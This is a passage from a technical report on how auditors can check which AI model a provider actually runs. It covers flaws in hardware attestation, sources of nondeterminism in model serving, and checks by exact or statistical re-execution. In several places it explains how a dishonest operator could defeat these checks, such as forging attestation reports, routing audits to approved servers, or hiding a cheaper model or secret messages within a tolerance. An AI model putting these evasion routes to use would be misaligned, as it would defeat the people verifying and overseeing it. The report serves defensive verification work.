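|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | None |
| DDRop | One brief physical visit and control of the host's software | DDR5 servers with Intel TDX, Intel Scalable SGX (a TEE for single programs) or AMD SEV-SNP | No simple software patch |
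| Fabricked | Control of the hypervisor and motherboard firmware | AMD EPYC; shown on Zen 5, with updates also for Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Firmware updates |

The companies could not easily fix the physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers had stronger memory protection but covered only 512 MB. The server versions gave up some of that protection to cover up to 1 TB. A 140 GB model needs the larger size, so for now its operator has to accept the weaker protection.

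Leaving physical attacks out of scope is reasonable when the hospital rents a server from a large cloud company. That company has little to gain from reading one hospital's notes, and a technician would have to open the right machine unobserved. It is much less reasonable when an AI company runs a model in its own data centre and sends attestation reports to an auditor. The company owns the servers, employs the technicians, and can spend months preparing a machine before the auditor asks for a report. It may also have a strong motive, such as hiding an unapproved model. The equipment for either physical attack costs no more than about $1,000. In this case, by excluding physical attacks, the manufacturers leave out the adversary that most worries the auditor.

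The same problem arises when a model's owner sends encrypted weights to a customer's building. Chuang and colleagues found it in blockchain services too, where anyone could join with their own TEE hardware. Those services used TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, but server TEEs depend on the operator for physical security.

An auditor can still learn something from a report on a machine that the company owns. The report would show if the wrong version had been installed by accident, or if an employee who can't tamper with the hardware had made a change. To forge it, someone in the company would have to carry out a technical attack, which is riskier than sending a false statement. But because forgery is possible, the auditor should not treat the report as proof that the company is honest.

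Even if a cloud company means well, a signed report may not be trustworthy. De Meulemeester and colleagues list dishonest contractors, tampering during delivery and government-compelled access among the ways someone could install their device.

### Reaching the wrong machine

A genuine report is of little use if the hospital's notes go somewhere else. Most internet connections use TLS, the protocol behind "https". The two sides begin with a handshake, in which they agree on encryption keys and the server usually proves its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so the client can check what software is running at the other end. Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues explain in *Separate but Together* that the client needs a guarantee that the encrypted channel ends inside the TEE.

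*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that two leading designs do not let a client confirm whose server it has reached. Both replaced the server's ordinary certificate with attestation evidence, which identifies the software but not whose server is running it. An attacker can therefore divert the client to a different machine. According to the IETF's working draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), the attacker needs the attestation key of just one machine anywhere in the world. TEE.fail showed that an attacker can obtain such a key.

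Fixing this problem still leaves a related one, the relay attack, in which the client verifies a report from a genuine machine while its connection ends at the attacker's. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) examined seven ways of tying a report to a connection during the handshake. All seven failed when checked with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks.

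This finding led to a vulnerability entry. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* lists Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, as vulnerable from version 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel. The attacker must first obtain the server's temporary private key for the connection. The report covers that key but not the connection itself, so anyone with the key can present the report as their own.

Researchers disagree about how hard it would be to get that key. Sakurai argues that it would take a physical attack, but excludes software bugs from the analysis. Sardar and colleagues maintain that an attacker doesn't need physical access, because faulty code can leak a key and poor random numbers on the server may make it guessable. They note that some AMD Zen 5 processors returned insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. Ignoring bugs seems too optimistic for an AI server, where a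 large and frequently updated inference engine may share a virtual machine with the keys.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, stresses that the flaw lies in how these designs tie the report to the connection, and that the hardware's root of trust is intact. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells confidential computing products, but the distinction is correct. Developers can therefore fix this flaw in software, unlike TEE.fail. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5, higher than Fabricked's, while TEE.fail has no CVE entry. A security team that ranks its work by these scores could overlook TEE.fail, even though that attack yields signing keys.

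Several developers have responded. Cocos AI published an advisory in March 2026. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its vulnerable implementation, and the affected IETF draft was withdrawn. Privasys, another developer, switched to attestation after the handshake in September. That month, Sardar and colleagues still listed Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system as vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* identifies Meta's system as Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp.

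The IETF has not settled on a replacement. Its SEAT working group is making formal verification part of its standards work, according to SC Media. One draft under discussion keeps attestation during the handshake and adds a second round afterwards. Sardar and colleagues argue that the second round makes the first unnecessary, but their own document is an individual submission, not an IETF position.

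They recommend attesting after the handshake and including in the report a value derived from that connection's secrets. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents a tool that ties attestation to the current connection without changing the application or its TLS library, which could make the switch easier for existing services. Cohere encrypts each request with a key from the report, which also limits what a relay can do as long as the matching private key stays in the TEE.

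### Weeks of service after one report

The remaining assumption is that nothing relevant has changed since the measurement. A busy AI service runs for weeks on many machines, and each of a customer's requests may reach a different one.

Suppose a provider has 50 servers, one of which runs an unapproved model. The load balancer picks servers at random, and once a day a customer attests whichever server it reaches. Over 30 days, the chance of finding the bad server is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. A dishonest provider can reduce this to zero by sending every attestation request to an approved server.

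If the customer encrypts each request to a key that only the attested machine holds, no other server can read it. However, providers have good reasons to share keys among servers, such as keeping a conversation going when one machine fails. Attesting one server then gives assurance about the others only if every server had to pass the same check to receive the key, so the customer also needs evidence of the key service's policy for releasing keys.

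Adapters can change the model during operation, because the vLLM engine can load a new one while running if the operator enables this. A small adapter for a model with 70 billion weights might have 33 million weights, or 66 MB at two bytes each. At 2 GB per second, the loader could hash it in about 0.03 seconds, so the extra measurement would add very little delay.

The result is harder to interpret because five adapters can load in 120 different orders, each with its own register value, so the verifier has to work through the event log. The log shows which adapters the server has loaded, but not which one it used for a particular answer. To check that, the customer needs a receipt that includes the adapter's hash.

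Other changes leave no record. An attacker who exploits a bug in the inference engine may alter the program in memory without loading a new file. A new report three weeks later then looks just like the one from startup. DDRop describes an attack on the hardware itself that copied a protected virtual machine's memory and then restored the original data, leaving the machine's attestation status unchanged.

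### Possible remedies

Repeated attestation limits how long a recorded change can go unnoticed. If the hospital requests a new report every hour, it will learn of an unapproved adapter within an hour, provided that the loader measures adapters. Sardar and colleagues say that most uses of attestation need such repeated checks anyway. Repeated checks don't reveal changes that the machine never measured. A scheduled restart can clear some of those changes by loading and measuring everything again, though an attacker can still return through the same bug. With a daily restart, hashing the 140 GB model would take about 0.08% of the day, plus the time to load the model.

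**Revocation** lets a manufacturer withdraw the certificate of a stolen key. Somebody has to discover the theft first, and an ordinary customer can't detect it from a forged report with a valid signature. The manufacturer may also take time to act. Revocation is a poor answer to TEE.fail and DDRop as a whole, because the weakness is in the design of whole generations of processors, and revoking all their certificates would cut off every honest operator too.

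**Endorsement by the machine's owner** is meant to show where a server is and who controls it. AMD offers signing keys to registered cloud providers, and Intel lets a platform's owner sign a statement about its machines. In Sakurai's version, an organization signs the identifiers of its own processors, and the verifier compares them with the identifier in the evidence. This version supports Intel, AMD and Arm, and added about 5 milliseconds to verification in tests on Intel hardware. An organization can also withdraw its endorsement of a machine without waiting for the manufacturer. But the scheme assumes that the organization is honest and keeps its buildings secure, so if an AI company endorses its own servers, the auditor still has to trust the company.

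**Neutral hosting** puts the servers in a building that neither the AI company nor the auditor controls. A host that both accept would own the machines and decide who may touch them, while the company would supply the encrypted model. The Proof of Cloud Alliance does something similar, but only for processor identifiers. Several organizations jointly keep a registry of where particular processors are, and add machines by majority vote after checks that can include an in-person visit. Neutral hosting makes it much more reasonable for manufacturers to exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against. Insiders, tampered deliveries and government orders remain risks, and the host could still exploit a software-only flaw until the manufacturer fixes it. AI companies may also be reluctant to keep their most valuable weights in someone else's building.

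**Requiring evidence from several manufacturers** would force an attacker to defeat more than one design. A model's owner could split the key to the weights between a service that accepts only Intel machines and one that accepts only AMD machines. If each design had a 1% chance of being broken, the chance of both being broken would be higher than the 0.01% expected from independent failures, because Intel and AMD use similar memory encryption. TEE.fail and DDRop affected both. Combining an Intel processor with an NVIDIA GPU did not help against TEE.fail either, because the forged CPU report made a borrowed GPU report acceptable. Splitting the key would still protect against a flaw in only one design, such as Fabricked.

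An auditor could also send the same request to servers from two manufacturers and compare the answers, but the answers may differ even when both servers are correctly running the same model.

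## Why does the same model give different outputs, and can serving be made repeatable?

An honest server can give the hospital two different summaries of the same notes. Some of this variation comes intentionally from the random draws that choose tokens, and fixing the sampling seed makes those draws repeatable. The rest comes from numerical nondeterminism, which causes small differences in the logits between runs. Fixing the seed does not remove these differences, and they occur even at temperature 0, when the software draws no random numbers.

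Setting a seed doesn't always make sampling repeatable on a busy server. PyTorch, a library that many inference engines build on, normally samples tokens for a whole batch at once, so the other requests in a batch can affect a request's random draws. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how SGLang's developers fixed this in September 2025. The engine now computes random noise from each request's seed, adds it to the logits and picks the token with the highest total. The same logits and seed then always give the same token, so the remaining problem is making the logits repeatable.

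### Rounding errors and near-ties

Models compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding the last 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238 rounds to 1240. So (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), although the two are equal in exact arithmetic.

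The number formats that computers use have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He for Thinking Machines Lab, explains how it affects language models. In one example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. In another, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gives 102 different totals.

Such small errors rarely change the text, because one token usually scores well above the rest. They matter when two tokens nearly tie. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If "improved" has a logit of 14.0625 and "recovered" has 14, a rounding error that lowers the first logit by one step makes them tie, and SGLang then picks whichever comes first in the vocabulary.

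At temperatures above zero, a fixed seed does not guarantee the same output, because rounding can change the token probabilities. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1, the top token has a probability of 0.6652, so a random draw of 0.6653 selects the second token. If rounding raises that probability to 0.6654, the same draw selects the top token.

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath et al., 2026) measured how a single changed token affects the rest of an answer. The researchers ran 350 requests from real chatbot conversations through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again at six requests per second so that the server batched them. Each answer was 512 tokens long. The two versions typically matched for the first few hundred tokens, and some matched throughout. After the first different token, most answers diverged almost completely.

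### Why batch size is the main cause

A GPU does its arithmetic in kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). Thinking Machines Lab points out that the kernels that run a language model almost never use atomic adds, in which cores add to a shared total as they finish. Atomic adds can make results vary because the sum depends on the order in which the cores finish, which is unpredictable. This is a popular explanation for numerical nondeterminism. When the lab's test multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

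A server that received exactly the same requests at the same times would therefore give the same answers. In practice, the number of requests in a batch varies with demand, and kernels divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. Suppose the row is 1230, 4, 4 and 4, and each sum again keeps three digits. If the batch has only this row, the kernel splits it between two cores to keep both busy, and gets (1230 + 4) + (4 + 4) = 1240. If the batch has four rows, each core has enough work without splitting any of them, so one core adds the same row from left to right and gets 1230.

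Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". When the lab repeated the test with kernels that do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same.

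The variation can also change whether an answer is right. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on an SGLang server and got different answers to 33 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

It helps auditors that a request's output doesn't depend on the text of the other requests in its batch. When Cankaya (2026) replaced that text in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, the output of the request under test never changed. Only the shape of the batch had an effect. Cankaya also ran unmodified engines with the hardware, software and batch size held constant, and the results were identical to the last bit, except for a few models with integer quantization, whose kernels still used atomic adds. One of them, Qwen3-8B, became repeatable when Cankaya switched to a different kernel for the same quantized weights.

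### GPU types, parallelism and experts

The type of GPU affects the result because the chip's circuits determine how it groups some additions. Chips also approximate functions such as exponentials slightly differently. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarizes tests from *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), which ran models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. The outputs of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working, diverged on essentially every problem within about 100 tokens.

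The way an engine divides a model among GPUs can also change the output. If each GPU holds whole layers and passes its results to the next, the arithmetic stays the same. Cankaya confirmed this by running one model on one, two and four GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within each layer, so several GPUs each compute part of a sum and then add their partial results. If every result is rounded to three significant digits, one GPU adding 1230, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right gets 1230, while two GPUs that each add two of the numbers get 1240. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2026), Zhang, Ding and colleagues found that changing only the number of GPUs in this arrangement changed Qwen3-8B's accuracy on competition problems by more than 4%.

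Mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest open models, can magnify small rounding differences. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. When two experts are nearly tied for the last place, rounding can change which one is chosen. The token then goes through different weights, and the resulting difference is much larger than a rounding error.

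Finally, the engine may split a single request in different ways. It might process a long prompt in several chunks when the server is busy, or reuse cached results from an earlier request with the same opening. Both change how the model groups its sums over the prompt, even if the batch size stays the same.

### How batch-invariant kernels work

A kernel is batch-invariant if it adds up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Operations that treat each number separately already have this property. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three that involve sums:

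1. **Normalization** rescales the values for each token, using a sum over those values. The new kernel always gives a token's whole sum to one core. In a small batch, some cores have nothing to do, but the kernel leaves them idle instead of splitting a sum.
2. **Matrix multiplication** produces a grid of sums, which the kernel divides into tiles, with one core for each tile. Standard libraries change the tile size or split long sums when the batch is small. The new kernel uses one arrangement for every batch size.
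3. **Attention** combines information from all the earlier tokens, so the sum can be too long for one core. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250, with the number of pieces depending on how busy the GPU is. The new kernel fixes the size of a piece, for example at 256 tokens, which gives three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The engine also has to store new tokens alongside the cached ones before it computes the sum, since otherwise the boundary between them would shift the pieces.

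The slowdown comes from idle cores and from not using the fastest arrangement for each batch size. Thinking Machines Lab estimated that its matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library. Gond and colleagues measured a 63% performance loss for the same kernels on a matrix from Llama-3.1-8B, so the slowdown varies a good deal with the hardware and the shape of the matrix.

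SGLang adopted the approach within weeks, and vLLM now has its own version, which vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page describes as a beta.

| | Original release | SGLang at launch | Current vLLM beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | September 2025 | Late 2026 |
| Slowdown reported by the developers | 62% with an improved attention kernel (from 26 to 42 seconds for 1,000 answers), 112% without it | 34% on average with two attention libraries, ranging from 24% to 46% | A general warning, with no figure |
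| Models | Demonstrated on Qwen3 | Dense models only, without experts | More than 40 tested, including mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 |
| Hardware | Tested on NVIDIA GPUs | NVIDIA, and AMD through one attention library | NVIDIA GPUs since the A100 generation, AMD Instinct GPUs and Intel GPUs |
| Tensor parallelism | Not covered | Repeatable on one or two GPUs | Repeatable, except when the data that GPUs combine is not a multiple of 16 bytes |

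The developers used different workloads, so their percentages can't be used to rank the engines. Xin and colleagues later compared both engines on two larger models, each spread over four GPUs. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per output token as its standard mode, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. A provider would probably not accept slowdowns of this size for all its traffic.

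Much of this slowdown may be avoidable. Cankaya reports that DeepSeek-V4's developers claim minimal overhead for their own batch-invariant kernels. Xin and colleagues found that many of the fast kernels are already batch-invariant when used alone. Results vary because the engine switches between kernels, or changes their settings, as the batch size changes. Detent fixes the few values that control these choices and tunes them to the expected traffic before the server starts. When tuned for each load, it took 4% to 17% longer per token than the standard engines. The fixed values become part of the serving configuration, so anyone who wants to repeat an answer later needs a record of them.

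Deterministic modes also do not always produce identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the logits stayed identical when the batch, the division of the prompt into chunks, or the use of cached results changed. It also compared generating an answer token by token with processing the finished answer in one pass. vLLM's mode passed every test on Llama-3.1-8B. SGLang's also passed with one attention library, but with another, only 3 of 384 comparisons between the token-by-token and single-pass results matched. On Gemma3-4B, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models, both engines had mismatches in every category.

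Those 384 comparisons matter for a re-execution check, in which an auditor runs a recorded request again on a trusted copy of the model. Because the auditor already has the whole answer, the model can process it in one pass, which is much faster than generating it again. An exact check can use this faster method only if both methods give the same bits. Qin and colleagues built an engine, Vosti, for which the two methods matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they used automated proof tools to verify its design. Vosti generated tokens between 1.36 and 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

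### Repeatable answers without new kernels

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, including those that nobody will check. Gond and colleagues measured SGLang's throughput at 845 tokens per second with ten ordinary requests and 931 with eleven. When the eleventh request needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to 415.

Their system, LLM-42, released in January 2026, keeps the fast kernels and corrects their results when necessary. For a request that needs a repeatable answer, it works as follows:

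1. The engine generates a set number of tokens in the usual way, in whatever batch is convenient, but does not yet release them to the user.
2. It runs those tokens through the same model again, in a batch of fixed shape. The fixed shape keeps the order of addition the same each time. This takes one pass for the whole group of tokens, so it is much cheaper than generating them.
3. If the second run agrees with every token, the engine releases them all. If it disagrees, the engine keeps the tokens before the disagreement, replaces the first wrong token with the one from the second run, and discards the rest.
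4. The engine replaces the cached values for the accepted tokens with those from the second run, so that earlier rounding differences cannot affect later tokens. It then continues from there.

If the fast run produces "has recovered well" and the second run gives "improved" after "has", the engine replaces "recovered" with "improved", discards "well", and continues from there. With one such request among the 11, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, about 2% fewer than in the ordinary mode.

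Checking more tokens at a time is more efficient per token, but more tokens have to be recomputed after a disagreement. In a test with 32 tokens per check, the engine recomputed 6.8% of tokens, compared with 46.4% at 256. LLM-42 therefore checks small groups of tokens from several requests together.

Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 discarded a higher share of tokens on other models. With 64 tokens per check, it discarded 18% on Qwen3-8B, 24% on Qwen3-32B and 45% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model similar in total size to the 32B model. They suggest that changes in the choice of experts explain the last figure, which fits how routing works, but they did not test this directly.

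CoRun, which Zhao and colleagues published in August 2026, avoids both special kernels and discarded tokens. Most standard kernels treat every position in a batch alike as long as the batch has the same shape, so CoRun keeps the shape constant. It processes each prompt alone, then decodes in batches of a fixed size (256 in the paper's tests), filling any empty places with dummy tokens. It also ties the random numbers to the request, so a request gets the same draws wherever it sits in the batch. For the few operations that would still depend on position, it uses a fixed order of addition. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape and keeps standard kernels, but makes output repeatable only for selected requests.

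CoRun processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. On each of three large models, 32 prompts gave identical tokens and probabilities whether they ran alone or together. The answers were at most eight tokens long, far shorter than the 102 tokens the Feynman answers shared. But identical probabilities are much stronger evidence than identical text, and the paper also proves the method works for answers of any length if the kernels behave as described.

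The best choice depends on how many requests need repeatable answers. LLM-42 suits a public service where only a few do, while CoRun suits large batches of test questions, where every answer should be repeatable and the batch stays nearly full. With only one request running, CoRun was slower than batch-invariant vLLM when the batch had more than 64 places. The two teams disagree about how LLM-42 performs when every request needs a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of their workloads, whereas Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant vLLM. Neither result is conclusive, because each team compared its own system with a different rival.

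### Keeping results the same on more GPUs

LLM-42 and CoRun handle changes in the batch but require a fixed number of GPUs. Zhang and colleagues remove that restriction for tensor parallelism with tree-based kernels. These kernels add numbers in pairs, then add the pairs' totals in pairs, and so on, always following the same tree. The four numbers from the earlier example always give (1230 + 4) + (4 + 4) = 1240. One GPU can do all three additions, or two GPUs can add one pair each and then combine the totals. The result is the same either way because the additions follow the same tree and are rounded at the same points.

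The team tested Qwen3-8B under 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. For each competition problem, standard kernels gave 12 different answers on average. Batch-invariant kernels reduced this to about eight, and adding the tree-based kernels reduced it to one. In a separate speed test, using both kinds of kernel together increased the time for a complete answer by 22% to 63%. The 12 combinations did not mix GPU types, and the method doesn't make different types give the same output.

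An auditor whose hardware differs from the provider's has other options. ReproFuse, the system in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, uses only arithmetic operations that every GPU rounds in the same standard way. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) replaces floating-point numbers with integers to avoid this rounding, and gets identical logits on two processor families. Both approaches require the provider to change how it runs the model.

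A checker can instead imitate the provider's GPU in software. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduced large GPU matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary CPU, given only the type of GPU. Cankaya extended this to a complete run through Qwen3-4B, a small model, and reproduced the main parts of its layers exactly for four types of NVIDIA GPU. The emulator does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or GPUs from other manufacturers.

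### Checking by exact equality

EigenAI, a commercial platform built on the Ethereum blockchain, uses repeatable serving to settle disputes about AI outputs. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe the process:

1. The customer signs a request that specifies the model, GPU type, software versions, sampling settings and seed.
2. An operator runs the request and signs a receipt with hashes of the request and the output. It publishes the receipt together with encrypted copies of both.
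3. For a limited time, anyone can challenge the result. A committee of other operators then runs the request again inside TEEs, where they can decrypt it.
4. If at least two thirds of the committee get exactly the same bytes, the result stands. Otherwise, the original operator loses money that it deposited in advance.

The customer should fix the seed before the operator starts. An operator that could choose the seed might try thousands and keep the answer it liked best, and any of those answers would pass the check.

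The deposit lets occasional checks deter cheating. If cheating earns G, the deposit is S and the chance of a challenge is π, the operator's expected gain is (1 − π)G − πS. With a gain of $1,000 and a deposit of $99,000, cheating loses money on average once the chance of a challenge exceeds 1%. This assumes an honest committee. Customers also have to trust the committee's TEEs to keep their prompts secret, and attacks such as TEE.fail weaken that protection.

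Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines. The hashes of the prompts, logits and tokens matched in all 10,000 runs. No hashes matched between an A100 and an H100, although the logits differed by only about 10⁻⁷. Much of the text may still have been the same, since the hashes also covered the logits. During testing, the team also traced some mismatches to faulty memory and fixed them by turning on the hardware's error correction.

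The table lists what has to match for an exact check, and which requirements a provider or checker can remove.

| What must match | Why it affects the result | How to remove the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, precision and adapters | They define the calculation | Not possible |
| Sampling settings and seed | They determine which token the software picks | Not possible |
| Engine, numerical libraries and drivers | A new version may use different kernels | No general method |
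| GPU type | Chips group and round numbers differently | Emulation, or arithmetic that is the same on every chip |
| Number of GPUs sharing each layer | It changes how partial sums combine | Tree-based kernels |
| Batch size | It changes the order of addition | Batch-invariant kernels, LLM-42 or CoRun |

In Cankaya's tests, moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, changed nothing on an A100, but switching between versions 11.8 and 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%. A checker can't tell in advance whether an update will change these values, so it has to keep old versions available for as long as someone might dispute an answer.

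### What an exact match can prove

Requiring an exact match gives a yes-or-no result. If a checker has to tolerate small differences, a provider can hide things within the tolerance, such as a slightly cheaper version of the model or a secret message in the choice of tokens. Cankaya therefore suggests that a provider keep its fast standard engine and record one extra number per step, the batch size. If the engine mixes prompt processing with decode, the record also needs the length and stage of each request. The checker can use this record to recreate the same conditions and require identical bits.

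This method can also reveal requests of its own that a provider secretly adds to a batch, because the rounding will often differ from what the recorded batch size would produce. Batch-invariant kernels would remove this evidence, so a regulator who wants to detect unreported computation may prefer an engine whose results depend on the batch.

The checker should compare more than text, because a cheaper model may well give the same one-word answer as the approved one through a different calculation. Cankaya proposes that the provider also record a hash of the model's internal values near the end of the calculation. These values depend on almost everything before them, so the checker can detect a substituted model even when the answer is short.

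Checking every answer would take a lot of computation, but a random sample is enough to catch a provider that cheats regularly. If a fraction p of the records is false, a sample of k records has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of including at least one false record. With one false record in 1,000, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of catching the provider, however many answers it serves. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya's estimates imply that about 30 server CPUs could check 3,200 typical requests a day by emulation.

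Re-execution also gives some protection if attestation fails. An operator who forges a report with a stolen signing key still cannot make a different model's calculations match. The checker needs the right weights and an answer that a customer actually received, since a dishonest provider could otherwise prepare a clean set of records for inspection. The temperature and seed fields that Tsyrulnikov considers adding to inference receipts would also be more useful, because a checker could confirm their values by rerunning the request.

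A mismatch is harder to interpret than a match because it may come from a dishonest provider, a faulty memory chip, or an unrecorded software update. An auditor therefore needs to investigate before making an accusation. The checker also needs the prompt and the full weights, which their owners may want to keep secret. Even a perfect match shows only that the approved model and settings produce that answer. Qin and colleagues note that a deterministic engine can make the same mistake every time.

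All this depends on the provider's cooperation. The provider has to either run a repeatable engine or record its batch sizes, and it has to keep to known software versions. Otherwise, an honest second run may give different bits, and the checker has to decide how much difference to accept.

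## How can an output be checked when an exact match cannot be expected?

A checker who reruns an honest server's answer and compares hashes will usually get a mismatch, because one different token changes the whole hash. If each token in the rerun has an independent 98% chance of matching the original, the chance that all 300 tokens of an answer match is 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. EigenAI avoids these mismatches by fixing the hardware and software. Alves and colleagues explain that its operators could otherwise settle disputes only by probability. A provider that mixes GPU types and often updates its engine can't offer identical reruns, so its checker has to measure how far an answer is from the expected one and decide how large a difference to accept.

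### Scoring each token against a shared seed

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) give the provider and the checker the same seed to remove variation from random sampling. Their method, Token-DiFR ("token divergence from reference"), measures the remaining difference, which comes from the logits.

It builds on Gumbel-Max sampling, which vLLM and most other modern engines use. For each token in the vocabulary, the engine draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and converts it to noise, g = −ln(−ln u). It then picks the token with the highest ℓ + T × g, where ℓ is the logit and T the temperature. Each token has the same probability of being picked as under the usual softmax formula.

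A check has four steps:

1. The customer sends a request with a seed, and the provider returns an answer.
2. The checker runs the prompt and the whole answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which gives the logits at every position.
3. At each position, the checker adds the noise from the seed and finds the token that it would have picked.
4. The checker scores the provider's token by how far its total falls short of the winner's.

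If v is the checker's token and c is the token that the provider claims, the score is

δ = (ℓ_v + T × g_v) − (ℓ_c + T × g_c)

Both logits come from the checker's copy of the model. The score is never negative, and it is zero when the tokens match. The checker always continues from the provider's text, so one disagreement does not spread to the rest of the answer as it would in an ordinary rerun.

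In this invented example, the temperature is 1 and the next word of the hospital's summary has three candidates. Each cell gives a logit before and after adding the noise.

| Token | Noise | Checker | Honest provider | Provider using 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| improved | 0.20 | 14.00 → 14.20 | 13.94 → 14.14 | 13.25 → 13.45 |
| recovered | 0.67 | 13.50 → 14.17 | 13.50 → 14.17 | 13.00 → 13.67 |
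| worsened | 1.11 | 12.00 → 13.11 | 12.00 → 13.11 | 12.75 → 13.86 |
| Token picked | | improved | recovered | worsened |
| Score | | | 14.20 − 14.17 = 0.03 | 14.20 − 13.11 = 1.09 |

A small rounding error made the honest provider pick a different word, but the two words were nearly tied, so the score was tiny. The 4-bit model picked a word that was far behind the top word on the checker's copy.

Some honestly generated tokens get an infinite score. Engines often exclude unlikely tokens before sampling, and rounding can push a token across the cut-off, so the checker's copy of the model gives it zero probability. This happened to roughly one in 1,000 or 2,000 honestly generated tokens in most of the team's tests. To keep such a token from dominating the result, the checker clips every score at a maximum. It then averages the clipped scores over a batch of tokens, which may come from many answers,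 and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold.

The checker calibrates the threshold by generating answers on set-ups it trusts, scoring them in the same way, and choosing a value that honest batches rarely exceed.

### What Token-DiFR detects

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They ran each model in nine configurations on the same 2,000 prompts, which gave up to about a million tokens per configuration. The reference configuration ran on an H200 GPU. Four others were honest variations that used A100 GPUs, split the model among four GPUs, or used different inference software. The remaining four each had one fault: 4-bit weights, an attention cache compressed to 8 bits, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed.

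The team measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random faulty batch scores higher than a random honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the table gives a stricter version that counts only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches.

| Fault | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
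| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The paper's headline result is an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. This is the ordinary AUC, without the 1% limit. Detecting the compressed cache on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

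The number of tokens needed depends on how much the scores vary. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 0.04 with 4-bit weights and close to zero for honest runs. Individual scores from the 4-bit model had a standard deviation of 0.21, so an average over 300 tokens has a standard error of 0.21/√300, or about 0.012. That puts 0.04 more than three standard errors above zero. The compressed cache raised the average by only about 0.01, so detecting it takes more tokens. Even the faulty models' tokens matched the checker's more than 90% of the time, and matches add nothing to the score.

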